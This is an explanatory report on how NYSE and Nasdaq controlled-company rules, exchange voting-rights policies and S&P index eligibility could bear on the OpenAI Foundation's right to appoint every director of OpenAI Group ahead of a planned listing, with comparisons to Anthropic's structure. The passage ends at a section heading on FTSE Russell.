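# Stock exchange rules and index eligibility for companies controlled through special rights

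## How a company can be controlled through special rights

Some companies sell shares to the public while one person, family, trust or foundation, which may own only a small part of the company, keeps the power to choose the board of directors. This power comes from special rights, which are terms in the company's charter (its founding legal document) that give some shares more say than others. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, holds such rights in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which is preparing to sell shares to the public. Whether the Foundation's power over the board would survive pressure from public investors depends partly on how these rights work and partly on who can change or limit them.

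### How ordinary shares elect a board

A share of common stock gives its holder part ownership of the company and, by default, one vote. Stockholders use their votes mainly to elect directors, usually at an annual meeting. The directors hire and dismiss the chief executive and approve large transactions. Since stockholders do not run the company, whoever chooses the directors has most of the power over it.

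Under the default rule in Delaware, where OpenAI and most large American companies are incorporated, each board seat goes to the candidate with the most votes. A bloc with 51% of the votes can therefore fill every seat, even if the other 49% vote together. The board's own nominees usually stand unopposed, and unhappy stockholders can do little more than withhold their votes. Because many small holders never vote, someone with 30% of the votes often controls a company without any special rights.

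### Three ways to separate control from ownership

Larkfield is an invented company with 1,000 shares and seven directors. The founder owns 150 shares and outside shareholders own the other 850. With one vote per share, the founder has 15% of the votes, and the outside shareholders can replace the whole board if they vote together.

The most common remedy for a founder who dislikes this is a class of shares with more votes per share. Alphabet and Meta both have shares with ten votes each. If the 150 shares held by Larkfield's founder carry ten votes each, the founder has 1,500 votes against the other shareholders' 850, or 64% of the total, and fills all seven board seats. The founder's percentage of the votes falls as the company issues new shares, however, and once Larkfield has sold another 650 ordinary shares, the founder no longer has a majority.

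A share with a fixed percentage of the votes avoids that problem. Suppose the founder gets one extra share that always carries 50.1% of the votes. That share has about 1,004 votes when there are 1,000 ordinary votes, and about 2,008 when there are 2,000, so the founder would keep a majority even if Larkfield issued a million new shares.

The remaining method divides up the board instead of changing the vote count. Larkfield's charter could create a separate class of shares, held only by the founder, that elects four of the seven directors, while the ordinary shares elect the other three. This is a special appointment right, meaning a right to elect or remove directors out of proportion to the money invested. The class might have no other votes and almost no economic value. It could also elect all seven directors.

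The table compares the founder's position before and after Larkfield sells 1,000 new ordinary shares to the public, which cuts the founder's ownership from 15% to 7.5%. "General vote" means a vote of the stockholders as a body, for example on a merger. The table counts only the seats the founder can fill even if every other holder objects.

| Arrangement | General vote, before | General vote, after | Seats, before | Seats, after |
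|---|---|---|---|---|
| One share, one vote | 15% | 7.5% | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Founder's shares carry ten votes | 64% | 45% | 7 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Extra share with 50.1% of votes | 58% | 54% | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Separate class elects four directors | 15% | 7.5% | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 |

In the last row, the founder controls the board but would lose a general vote. Outside shareholders could block a merger that the founder's directors proposed, but they could not install directors who would propose a different one. A company can also combine methods. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the founders of Anthropic, which listed on November 19, 2026, keep 50.1% of the general vote, while a trust appoints and removes four of the seven directors.

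Investors usually object that special rights can let the holder profit from decisions that hurt the company. If Larkfield's founder pushes through a deal that costs the company $100, the founder bears $15 of the loss and everyone else bears $85. The founder comes out ahead if the deal also brings a private benefit worth $20, and nobody can vote the founder's directors out. Defenders usually reply that the same protection lets a company stick with long projects, or with a purpose other than profit, when impatient shareholders would abandon them. Where the holder is a nonprofit, both sides accept that it may sometimes choose purpose over profit, but they disagree about whether the other shareholders should have to pay for most of that choice.

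### OpenAI's version

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In October 2025 it restructured the business as OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. OpenAI's *Our structure* reports that the OpenAI Foundation (the renamed nonprofit) then owned 26%, Microsoft roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Although a 26% stake would not ordinarily guarantee a board seat, the Foundation has a special right, which no other stockholder has, to appoint every director of OpenAI Group. It can also replace directors at any time, but the *November update* from the campaign group Not For Private Gain notes that its right to remove them is not exclusive.

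The 26% figure is more than a year old, and the Foundation's stake has probably fallen since. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) describes a funding round that closed around the end of March. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) had put the company's value before the new money at $730 billion. If the whole $122 billion bought new shares and the Foundation bought none, its stake would have shrunk to about 22%, though it could be a little higher for now because $35 billion of Amazon's contribution depends on later events. A public offering of new shares would reduce the stake again.

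OpenAI valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion at the restructuring and at over $180 billion in February 2026. According to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), a tax filing listed $140.2 billion of equity plus rights to a further $26.8 billion of shares at the end of 2025. OpenAI describes the appointment right without tying it to a minimum stake. On that description, the Foundation could keep choosing the board as its percentage falls, much as Larkfield's founder does in the last row of the table.

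A nonprofit has no stockholders, so the Foundation's own board decides how to use the right. Most of its members also sit on the board of OpenAI Group. At the restructuring, the only exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined on the same terms in September 2026. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* that two bankers, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both boards in July. If the Foundation wanted to remove the company's directors, its board would mostly be voting on its own members. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the 2025 settlement protects the nonprofit's role better than earlier proposals did, but worries that directors who serve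 on both boards will be dazzled by the potential profits.

OpenAI's history gives some reason to distinguish having a power from being able to use it. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees revolted and investors pressed for a reversal. Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors behind the dismissal left. Although this happened at a private company under its older structure, the decision was undone despite the board's legal authority, and investors helped undo it without needing any votes.

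### Where the listing stands

OpenAI confidentially filed for an initial public offering (IPO), a first sale of shares to the public, on June 8, 2026. A confidential filing lets regulators review the paperwork before investors can see it. *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company had not settled on a date and thought some of its plans would be easier to carry out while private. Until OpenAI publishes a prospectus, nobody outside the process can check how it intends to present the Foundation's rights to buyers, or whether it plans to change them.

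OpenAI is now expected to go public in 2027. In August its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would be public in 2027, or sooner if growth held up, according to a CNBC report relayed by The Next Web's *OpenAI’s CFO told staff it will go public in 2027, or sooner* (2026). In September Altman ruled out 2026, citing the work still needed on safety and alignment and on cooperation between industry and governments (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). On November 4 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at a conference that he believed the company would be ready in 2027 and, when asked, that it could list that year (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

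Investors can ask for more in return for their money if OpenAI badly needs it. Friar told staff that the $122 billion round gave the company flexibility on timing, and OpenAI has kept raising private money since. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) covered one reported deal in early November, and Kitson described talks on a round of around $30 billion, partly to provide a reserve in case the listing is delayed. OpenAI still has a strong reason to list eventually, because Amazon's $35 billion arrives only if it goes public or reaches a technological milestone. But it does not appear to have to accept whatever terms public investors propose.

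### Who could press on the Foundation's rights

Four kinds of organisation could push against the Foundation's rights once OpenAI lists.

- Stock exchanges, here the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) and Nasdaq, set the conditions for listing and can turn away or remove a company that breaks them. They also excuse a "controlled company", one where a single holder or group has more than half the votes for directors, from some of their rules on boards.
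- Index providers, such as S&P Dow Jones Indices and FTSE Russell, decide which shares belong to a stock index and how much each one counts.
- Large investors, such as pension funds and asset managers, can refuse to buy, offer a lower price, or vote against management after they have bought.
- Proxy advisers, chiefly the firms ISS and Glass Lewis, recommend to investors how to vote at shareholder meetings. Their advice carries weight because a big fund may hold shares in thousands of companies and cannot study every ballot closely.

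The last two usually work through votes, and their most familiar protest is a vote against a director. That vote may not be available at a company where one class elects the entire board. Outside shareholders would still vote on matters such as mergers, and they could complain in public or sell. But if the Foundation's right passes unchanged into a listed OpenAI, pressure through price and access to the market seems likely to matter more than pressure at the annual meeting.

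### Why index funds matter to a new listing

An index fund holds the shares in its index, in the same proportions. Its managers do not evaluate companies, which is why it is cheap to run, and they cannot sell a company's shares in response to its governance. When an index provider adds a company, every fund that tracks the index has to buy the shares.

How much index funds buy usually depends on a company's free float, the portion of its stock that the public can trade. Index providers generally exclude strategic holdings, and many also exclude shares whose owners have agreed not to sell for a period after the listing. An index that weights by free float counts a $1 trillion company with a 10% free float as a $100 billion company. If funds tracking that index own a fifth of every member's float, they must together buy $20 billion of the new shares, more or less regardless of price. Other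 investors know this and may buy ahead of them. Managers who pick their own stocks also feel pressure to buy, since clients compare their results with the index and not owning a large member can make them look bad.

OpenAI's float would start out small relative to the company's size. The Foundation and Microsoft together held about 53% at the restructuring, and an index provider would probably treat both stakes as strategic.

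Exclusion from a major index would thus deprive a new company of a large group of dependable buyers. This gives index providers an influence over special rights that no individual fund has, at least while a founder or foundation is still deciding what terms to offer. Once the company is in the index, investors have much less influence. Index funds then own a large block of its shares and cannot threaten to sell, so they can only vote and try to persuade. Their votes would count for less than usual at a company whose outside shareholders elect no directors.

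## What NYSE and Nasdaq rules exempt a controlled company from

OpenAI needs an exchange to list its shares before any index provider will consider them. A company can probably have a special appointment right without using the exemption that NYSE and Nasdaq give controlled companies, so the exemption matters less to the OpenAI Foundation than one might expect. Each exchange also has a voting-rights policy that restricts how a listed company can change the voting rights of its existing shareholders. A right like the Foundation's is much safer under those policies if it exists before the listing than if the company tries to add it afterwards.

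### Who counts as a controlled company

Under section 303A.00 of NYSE's *Listed Company Manual*, a company is controlled if an individual, a group or another company holds "more than 50% of the voting power for the election of directors". Nasdaq's Rule 5615(c) uses the same test.

A holder must have more than half the votes, so exactly half is not enough. Practical control without a majority doesn't count either. Larkfield stops being a controlled company once a sale of new stock reduces the founder's ten-vote shares to less than half the votes, even though the 45% the founder still holds would win most elections.

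The test is based on votes for directors, not on ownership or votes on other matters. NYSE's wording was looser in 2004, when a release from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, gave the test as "more than 50% of the voting power", with no mention of directors. The distinction makes no difference at most companies, where the same shares vote on everything, but it matters a great deal when a separate class elects the board, because the holder of that class may have a small share of the general vote.

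The remaining words, "an individual, a group or another company", are less precise. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit corporation, so it should count as another company. A trust fits slightly less clearly, but the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which governs exchanges, defines "company" broadly enough to include trusts, and an exchange would probably read its own rule the same way.

The law firm Morrison & Foerster explains in *EGC Corporate Governance Practices* (2018) that a shareholder group's total can include shares under voting agreements about the election of directors. Under Nasdaq's interpretive material, shareholders form a group only if they have publicly filed a notice that they are acting as one. So although the Foundation and Microsoft together held a majority of OpenAI at the restructuring, their stakes would not have made it a controlled company without some agreement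 between them.

### What a controlled company can skip

The table sets out the main board requirements at both exchanges.

| Requirement | Ordinary listed company | Controlled company |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of independent directors | Required | Optional |
| Independent directors decide or recommend executive pay | Required | Optional |
| Independent directors choose or recommend board nominees | Required | Optional |
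| Independent audit committee of at least three | Required | Required |
| Regular board sessions without management | Required | Required |
| Disclosure of the exemptions used | Not applicable | Required if it uses any |

Nasdaq justifies the exemption by saying that ownership gives majority shareholders the right to select directors and control decisions such as executive pay. It would be odd to make a parent company that owns 80% of a subsidiary let a committee of outsiders choose the subsidiary's directors. The argument is weaker for a holder with 26% of the equity, and weaker still for a holder with none, who loses little from a bad choice. But neither exchange requires a minimum equity stake, so a company qualifies if a holder has enough votes, however little that holder has invested.

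An independent director is one who has no material tie to the company under the exchange's rules. On NYSE, the board must determine this, but some ties automatically disqualify a director. For example, a director is not independent if the company employed them within the last three years, or paid them more than $120,000 in any twelve-month period within those years, excluding board fees and some deferred pay. Because NYSE is concerned with independence from management, even a large shareholding does not by itself disqualify a director, and a director appointed by a controlling holder can still be independent.

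Charitable ties can count against a director's independence, which could matter where the holder is a nonprofit. If an independent director is also an executive officer of a tax-exempt organisation, the company has to disclose donations to it that exceed, in a single year, the greater of $1 million or 2% of the organisation's revenue. NYSE also reminds boards to consider whether such a relationship is material. An unpaid or modestly paid seat on the Foundation's board is a weaker tie than running the Foundation, so most of OpenAI's directors could plausibly qualify as independent. OpenAI might then have a majority of independent directors even though the Foundation had appointed all of them.

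OpenAI Group could probably meet the nominating-committee rule, although this looks harder because the Foundation, rather than a committee of the company, chooses the directors. NYSE lets nominations bypass the committee where a company has a legal duty, "by contract or otherwise", to let a third party make them. Its examples include shareholder agreements and preferred stock whose holders may elect directors after the company misses a dividend. Those rights usually cover a few seats, whereas the Foundation fills every seat, which would leave a nominating committee with little to do. That would be awkward, but it doesn't look like a breach. OpenAI could therefore probably list on NYSE with the Foundation's right intact and still follow the ordinary board rules. The controlled-company exemption would save it some trouble and give it more freedom in choosing directors, but wouldn't lift the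 conditions that Delaware and California attached to its board in 2025.

### The audit committee

The audit committee oversees the company's accounts and its outside auditor. Congress required independent audit committees in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, and the SEC implemented the requirement in 2003 through Rule 10A-3. Because the requirement comes from federal law, an exchange cannot waive it for controlled companies.

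Rule 10A-3 is stricter than the exchanges' general definition of independence. Audit committee members may not accept consulting, advisory or other fees from the company, apart from pay for board work. They also may not be an "affiliated person" of the company, which generally covers anyone who controls it, is under its control, or shares a controller with it. NYSE also requires the committee to have at least three members, all of them financially literate and one with accounting or financial management expertise.

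Rule 10A-3 exempts a person from the affiliation test if they sit on the boards of both a company and its affiliate, are otherwise independent of both, and receive only ordinary board pay from each. This matters for OpenAI because the Foundation is an affiliate of OpenAI Group, which it controls, and most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. A Foundation director who meets these conditions can sit on OpenAI Group's audit committee, though an executive of the Foundation probably could not.

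The other duties that still apply to controlled companies are light, and none gives outside shareholders a say in who the directors are. On NYSE, non-management directors must meet regularly without management, and if any of them is not independent, the independent directors must also meet alone at least once a year. Nasdaq requires the independent directors to meet alone regularly. A controlled company that relies on an exemption must also disclose this under SEC rules. NYSE had its own disclosure requirement before it amended its rules in 2009 (SEC order, 2009), and its manual now refers companies to the SEC's Regulation S-K.

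### What happens when control ends

A company that stops being controlled has up to a year to catch up. On NYSE the steps are:

- On the day its status changes, it needs at least one independent member on its nominating committee and one on its pay committee, and both committees' charters must be on its website.
- Within 90 days, a majority of each committee must be independent.
- Within one year, both committees must be fully independent and independent directors must make up a majority of the board.

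Nasdaq sets the same timetable for the board and the two committees. For Larkfield, the timetable would start when the sale of new shares took the founder below half the votes. The founder would have to find enough independent directors, but would not have to give up any shares or votes.

A newly listed company that was never controlled gets a similar one-year phase-in, counted from the listing, and can also phase in its audit committee. NYSE requires the committee to have one independent member by the listing date, a majority within 90 days of the date the registration statement takes effect (when the SEC clears the offering to go ahead), and only independent members within a year of that date. If NYSE or Nasdaq told OpenAI that it was not a controlled company, the immediate consequence would be a timetable for recruiting independent directors, and the Foundation's right would not change.

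There seems to be no reliable count of how many large listed companies use the exemption. Railpen's *Undermining the shareholder voice* (2023) gives the nearest figure, which it takes from ISS. In 2019, 7% of companies in the Russell 3000, an index of about 3,000 American companies, had two or more share classes with different voting rights. This is a poor substitute because some multi-class companies have no majority holder, some single-class companies do, and a controlled company can choose to follow all the ordinary rules anyway.

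### A foundation that elects every director

Suppose a foundation owns 26% of a company and holds a separate class of shares that alone elects the whole board. The foundation has 100% of the voting power for the election of directors, so the company is controlled under the present wording. This would still be true if the foundation's equity fell to 5%. Under NYSE's 2004 wording, the company's status would have been debatable, because the foundation might have had only 26% of the votes on everything else.

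Other stockholders may have some power to remove OpenAI's directors, since the Foundation's removal right is not exclusive. This should not affect whether OpenAI counts as a controlled company, because the definition mentions only the election of directors, but it could greatly affect how secure the directors feel.

The legal form of the right could change the result. Delaware law allows a charter to give one class of shares the power to elect some or all of the directors, and such a right is clearly voting power. If a company instead promised to nominate whomever the foundation chose, and all stockholders then voted on the nominees, the foundation would have only the votes attached to its 26% stake. The company would probably not be a controlled company, even if the foundation's candidates won every time. Until OpenAI publishes its prospectus, how the exchanges would classify it remains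 somewhat uncertain.

### A trust that elects four of seven

Anthropic's arrangement is the harder case. A trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders have 50.1% of the votes for the other three. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust's Class T shares have no votes on general matters and no economic rights. The founders' votes come from a single Class F share, which also has no economic rights and belongs to a company that the seven co-founders own.

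The definition is written as if voting power for directors were a single quantity, but here there are two separate elections. An exchange could combine the voting power in them in several ways.

| Way of counting | Trust | Founders' company |
|---|---|---|
| Seats that each holder can fill | 57% | 43% |
| Share of votes for each seat, averaged over seven seats | 57% | 21% |
| Votes for the three generally elected directors only | 0% | 50.1% |

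Some holder has more than 50% under every method of counting, so the company is controlled whichever method the exchange uses. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus describes it as a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules. The exemptions belong to the company, so for this purpose it rarely matters which holder has the majority. It would matter if one of them lost its majority. For example, if the founders' votes fell to 49%, the company would still be controlled based on the trust's board seats, but no longer based on the votes for the general directors.

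With slightly different numbers, the answer would be unclear from the start. If the trust elected three directors and the founders had 50.1% of the votes for the other four, the founders could fill 57% of the seats. But on the averaged count they would have 29% of the voting power and the trust 43%, so nobody would have a majority. The definition alone doesn't settle which method is right, so the exchange's staff would have to decide, probably in private discussions before the listing.

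Anthropic could also try to treat the trust and the founders as a group, which would control all seven seats, but it doesn't need this argument. Publicly filing that the trust acts together with the founders would also fit poorly with Anthropic's intention for the trust to operate as an independent body of trustees with no financial stake.

### How the exchanges came to protect existing votes

The controlled-company rules apply to whatever distribution of votes a company has. The exchange rules that determine whether a company may create a special right at all are the voting-rights policies in section 313 of NYSE's manual and Nasdaq's Rule 5640. Both bar a company from "disparately" reducing or restricting the votes of existing holders of its publicly traded common stock. A reduction is disparate if it falls on some holders and not others. The policies allow a company to sell ordinary new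 shares because every existing holder's percentage of the vote falls by the same proportion.

NYSE originally had a stricter standard, "one share, one vote", which barred listed companies from creating classes of stock with unusual voting provisions. It proposed modifying this standard in a filing with the SEC (NYSE, 1986). Hostile takeovers were common at the time, and many managers wanted shares that would let them keep control. NYSE risked losing their companies to more permissive exchanges.

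The SEC responded in 1988 with Rule 19c-4, which applied to every exchange. The text, reproduced in LegalFix's *Governing certain listing or authorization determinations by national securities exchanges and associations*, prohibited an exchange from listing a company whose actions had the effect of "nullifying, restricting or disparately reducing" the votes of its existing common shares. The rule did not prohibit unequal votes as such, and it did not restrict initial public offerings.

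The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, challenged the rule, and the federal appeals court in Washington struck it down in *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (1990). The SEC had relied on its power over proxies, the forms by which shareholders authorise someone else to vote for them. According to Securities Law Blog's *Nasdaq And NYSE MKT Voting Rights Rules* (2019), the court held that this power covers disclosure and procedure but not how many votes a share has, which remained a matter for state law.

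The SEC then got much of what it wanted by persuasion. Its chairman, Arthur Levitt, encouraged the exchanges to write a common minimum standard, and NYSE, the American Stock Exchange and Nasdaq's then parent proposed one in 1994. The SEC approved it that December in its *Order Granting Approval to Rule Changes* (1994). The exchanges still permitted whatever Rule 19c-4 had permitted but gave themselves more discretion over everything else. The SEC also noted that some other parts of the statute, which the court had not considered, might support a similar federal rule, but it has not adopted one on that basis.

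No federal rule limits how a company divides votes between its classes of stock. The validity of the OpenAI Foundation's right depends on Delaware law, and the exchange decides whether a company with that right can list.

### Why a right that predates the listing is safer

The policies allow a company to go public with unequal voting rights. The SEC reasoned in 1994 that an initial public offering cannot disenfranchise public shareholders because there aren't any yet. People who buy in the offering can read about the special rights and decide whether the price makes up for them. In the SEC's example, a company that has a lower-voting Class A and a higher-voting Class B when it goes public can generally issue more of both later. If it has only Class A when it goes public, it cannot create a Class B with more votes afterwards.

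The SEC's example concerned votes per share, but the same reasoning should apply to a class that elects the whole board. The exchanges also accept public shares with even weaker rights. NYSE's manual permits non-voting common stock with certain safeguards, and Snap sold non-voting shares to the public in its 2017 offering.

The reasoning assumes that buyers choose to accept the terms, but savers in an index fund get the shares without anyone deciding that the price is fair. This weakness is a reason for index providers to set their own conditions, but it has no obvious effect on what the exchanges permit.

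Nasdaq is much stricter with companies that are already public. According to Securities Law Blog, an investor's right to nominate or designate directors at such a company should be in proportion to its stake. The company can round up to the next whole seat, unless that would give a board majority to an investor that owns less than half the company. On a five-member board, a 45% stake equals 2.25 seats, but Nasdaq would not accept rounding up to three because that would be a majority.

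The right also has to shrink if the investor's stake declines materially, whether because the investor sells or because the company issues more shares. Lawyers call this reduction a step-down. The right should end altogether once the stake falls below a set minimum. Under these rules, a foundation with 26% of a listed company could appoint at most three directors to a ten-member board, and would have to give up seats as its stake fell. A new right to appoint all ten directors would go far beyond what the rules allow.

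NYSE similarly limits an investor in a listed company to board representation "relatively proportionate" to its equity, but it has made exceptions. NYSE's *Voting Rights Interpretations Under LCM Section 313* (2010) collects rulings on individual companies, whose names it omits. In two rulings from 1996, NYSE let an investor elect a majority of the board after the company had gone public:

- One company needed cash to survive and to obtain bank loans. The investor committed to supply up to 64% of its equity capital, though its share could end up as low as 32% if existing shareholders bought some of the new stock themselves. In return it could elect four of seven directors. The right would end if the investor's holding fell below 20% of the equity, and in any case after 12 years.
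- The other company had approached more than 95 possible investors and received one proposal, for $45 million. The investor would have about 38% of the votes and elect a majority of the board for five years, as long as it kept at least 20% of the voting power.

NYSE emphasised in both rulings that the company was in financial distress. The rights also had time limits and required a minimum stake. OpenAI has described the Foundation's right without any such limits, and a company that can raise tens of billions of dollars privately could hardly claim to be in distress. These rulings would therefore be of little help to OpenAI if it listed without the Foundation's right and tried to create it later.

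Shareholder approval does not cure a violation either, according to Securities Law Blog. There is a case for this because small shareholders can have reasons to give up votes that are worth more to them collectively than individually. The SEC's order gives the example of a company that offers new shares with higher dividends and fewer votes in exchange for its existing shares. Each small holder might sensibly accept, since one person's votes rarely decide anything. If most of them accept and the insiders don't, the insiders gain control without paying for it.

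### How firmly the exchanges apply the policies

The exchanges have sometimes refused proposals with a legitimate business purpose. In 1999 a company asked NYSE for permission to give its controlling shareholder more 30-vote shares in return for one-vote shares of equal market value. The company wanted to issue shares to pay for acquisitions, and nobody doubted this motive. But the shareholder, which had about 56% of the votes, would not agree to any issue that took it below half. NYSE refused because the purpose of the swap was to entrench the shareholder's control. A company that lists with a multi-class structure therefore can't always use it to increase a founder's votes later.

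Nasdaq's policy affected Tesla in a similar way. Tesla's board said it wanted to give Elon Musk 25% of the votes, but the law professor Ann Lipton writes in a post carried by LexBlog that the policy prevented Tesla from doing so without also giving him the stock that went with them.

The policies are open to interpretation, though. In 2010, NYSE allowed an exchange of higher-voting for lower-voting shares because the controlling shareholder promised to stay at 76% of the votes. Clearway Energy, an NYSE company, later appeared to model its own plan on that ruling. It would convert one-vote shares into shares with a hundredth of a vote, and its controlling shareholder would put some shares into a voting trust to keep its voting power at 55%. Lipton points out that the trust would also have let the shareholder sell stock without losing votes, which the 2010 ruling had not involved. A pension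 fund sued in Delaware and dropped its claims as moot after Clearway amended the plan, so the lawsuit seems to have done more than the exchange to protect the other shareholders.

Both exchanges urge companies to consult them before doing anything that might violate the policies, and they can delist companies for violations. The exchanges can also refuse a new listing at their discretion. I doubt that power matters much for a company of OpenAI's size, given how much each exchange would want the listing.

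### What the policies mean for the Foundation

OpenAI has a strong reason to settle the Foundation's right to choose directors before going public. Either exchange should accept a right that is in the charter on the day of the offering. If the charter gave the Foundation only a bare majority of the seats, changing it later to give the Foundation the whole board would take votes away from public shareholders and probably violate the exchanges' policies.

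The policies do not prevent the Foundation's right from being weakened after the listing. They protect holders of publicly traded common stock, and the Foundation's special shares would presumably not be publicly traded. If the Foundation agreed to give public shareholders some of the board seats, those shareholders would gain votes and have no reason to object.

Such a concession would be much harder to reverse. Suppose that investors persuade the Foundation, a few years after the listing, to let public shareholders elect four of ten directors. If the Foundation later took the four seats back, it would reduce the votes of existing public shareholders, which would violate exchange rules even if those shareholders consented. The same would apply if the company wanted to revive the right after it expired under a sunset, a provision that ends special voting rights at a set date or event. Investors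 who want to reduce the Foundation's power therefore need to persuade it only once.

### Rule changes in 2025 and 2026

Neither exchange appears to have substantively changed its controlled-company exemption or voting-rights policy in 2025 or 2026. The 2026 text of NYSE's section 303A.00 lists its latest amendment as June 2023. Nasdaq revised its timetables for newly listed companies in 2024. An SEC document from August 2024 describes, among other changes, how such a company can phase in a three-member audit committee over a year.

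The more recent changes concern other subjects. In a January 2025 filing, Nasdaq (2025) proposed to remove its board diversity disclosure rules after a federal court threw out the SEC's approval of them. NYSE's *2026 Annual Guidance Letter* (2026) highlights NYSE Texas, an electronic exchange that opened in February 2025. Neither document indicates a plan to require sunsets, minimum stakes or votes for outside shareholders at companies that go public with special rights.

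## Why S&P excluded multi-class companies in 2017 and readmitted them in 2023

In March 2017 Snap, maker of the messaging app Snapchat, raised $3.4 billion on NYSE by selling non-voting shares. Hall, Kaplan and colleagues (2017), in *Snap Decision*, call it the first initial public offering of only non-voting shares. Snap's two other classes had one vote and ten votes per share, and its two co-founders kept nearly all the control. NYSE's rules allowed this, so investors who objected had to look beyond the exchange for someone to stop it.

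The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large asset owners, first wrote to Snap, together with 18 investors. Snap's chairman, Michael Lynton, replied that its share structure "prolongs our ability to remain a founder-led company" (Council of Institutional Investors, *Dual-Class Race To The Bottom Accelerates*, 2017). The Council then asked two index providers, S&P Dow Jones Indices (S&P) and MSCI, to keep Snap out of their indices so that index funds would not have to buy its shares. The Council's deputy director, Amy Borrus, told Reuters that it wanted them "at the least" to exclude new companies whose public shares had no votes (*Investor Group Seeks to Ban Snap From Indexes Over Voting Rights*, 2017).

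Neither S&P nor MSCI had a settled policy. MSCI announced on March 2 that Snap qualified for its USA index but reversed that decision the next day. David Blitzer, who chaired the committee overseeing S&P's indices, said S&P would in any case wait six to twelve months before adding a newly listed stock, and would use that time to study Snap's structure.

### What the consultations can show

Between April and June 2017, S&P, FTSE Russell and MSCI each asked the market how to treat companies with unequal voting rights. These consultations are probably the closest thing to a survey of what investors think about unequal votes, but they are not very good surveys, because the provider just publishes a questionnaire and waits for answers. People with strong views are the most likely to reply, and nobody knows how many others read the questions without replying.

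A simple count of responses also gives a small fund the same weight as a manager with trillions of dollars. Some investors were also represented twice. For example, Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, answered S&P directly and belonged to the Council, which was lobbying S&P at the time.

Most responses to the index providers' consultations are private. MSCI's *Consultation on the Treatment of Unequal Voting Structures* (2018) promised to keep feedback confidential unless a respondent asked for publication. S&P Dow Jones Indices (2022) offered copies of responses to a later consultation on request, with names removed, unless the respondent opted out on the survey form. The publicly available arguments come mostly from organisations that published their own letters.

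Respondents also state preferences that they may not act on when they invest. Reuters reported that investors "snapped up" Snap's shares even though the shares carried no votes. A fund manager can sincerely oppose non-voting stock and still buy it if the price looks good. The consultations are therefore decent evidence of which arguments have serious supporters, but weak evidence of how many investors agree with them. They are weaker still as evidence of whether any of those investors would refuse to buy shares in OpenAI.

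### S&P's decision of July 2017

On July 31, 2017, S&P Dow Jones Indices (2017) closed the S&P Composite 1500 to new companies with multiple share classes. The Composite 1500 consists of the S&P 500, which covers large companies, an index of medium-sized companies and an index of small ones. Multi-class companies already in the index, such as Alphabet and Facebook, could stay. S&P left its broadest indices, the S&P Total Market Index and the S&P Global BMI, open to companies with any voting structure, including those with non-voting shares.

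S&P treated the two groups of indices differently because they have different purposes. The broad indices are meant to represent everything investors can buy, and S&P concluded that governance should not affect which companies they include. The Composite 1500 is more selective. At the time, a company needed positive earnings and a free float of at least 50% to join, and S&P describes the members of the S&P 500 as leaders in their industries. An index that already excludes unprofitable companies isn't meant to cover the whole market, so one more condition is easier to justify. In a separate notice that day, S&P Dow Jones Indices (2017) said that multi-class companies tend to treat their classes of shareholders unequally on voting and other governance matters.

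S&P's consultation was about non-voting shares, but the ban went well beyond them. CFA Institute's *Comment on S&P Dow Jones Voting Rights Consultation* (2017) reproduces S&P's questions, and none concerns shares that merely have fewer votes than others. CFA Institute, a professional association for investment analysts and managers, wanted S&P to exclude only the non-voting shares themselves. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Consultation on the Eligibility of Non-Voting Share Classes* (2017) addresses only companies with no listed voting shares.

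S&P later reported that more than 80% of respondents had favoured some restriction on multi-class companies. That figure includes everyone who wanted a narrower rule than the ban, and S&P did not publish a breakdown, so it is unclear how many supported the ban itself.

S&P exempted existing members and set no deadline for them to change their voting structures, although CFA Institute suggested giving them a couple of years. Companies spun off from existing members could also join without meeting the criteria for outsiders, so a multi-class spin-off could enter the index while an unrelated company with the same structure could not.

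### Why the rule caught companies with equal votes

S&P did not initially define "multiple share class structures". The law firm Skadden (2017) warned that the phrase could cover any company with several classes of common stock, even one whose charter contained a sunset clause. This was roughly right. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Consulta sobre los criterios de elegibilidad según la clase accionaria* (2022), the Spanish edition of a later consultation, explains that in practice a company was ineligible if it reported more than one class of common stock on its balance sheet, regardless of how many votes each class had.

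This test excluded companies that used a structure called an "Up-C", which owners of a partnership often choose for tax reasons when they take the business public. Suppose the original owners keep 70% of a partnership and a new listed corporation owns the other 30%. The public buys Class A shares in the corporation, which carry votes and a claim on profits. The original owners receive Class B shares, which carry only votes, because their profits come directly from the partnership. If every share has one vote and the number of Class B shares matches the owners' stake, the owners have 70% of both the profits and the votes, and the public has 30% of each. The company would still fail the test because its balance sheet shows two classes of shares.

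Anyone can apply a balance-sheet test in a few minutes, but it doesn't measure control directly, so it could miss control that existed or indicate control where there was none. S&P's test did not count preferred stock as a second class. A company could therefore have passed if a foundation's special appointment right was attached to preferred stock, though it would have failed if the same right was attached to a second class of common stock.

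### FTSE Russell's minimum

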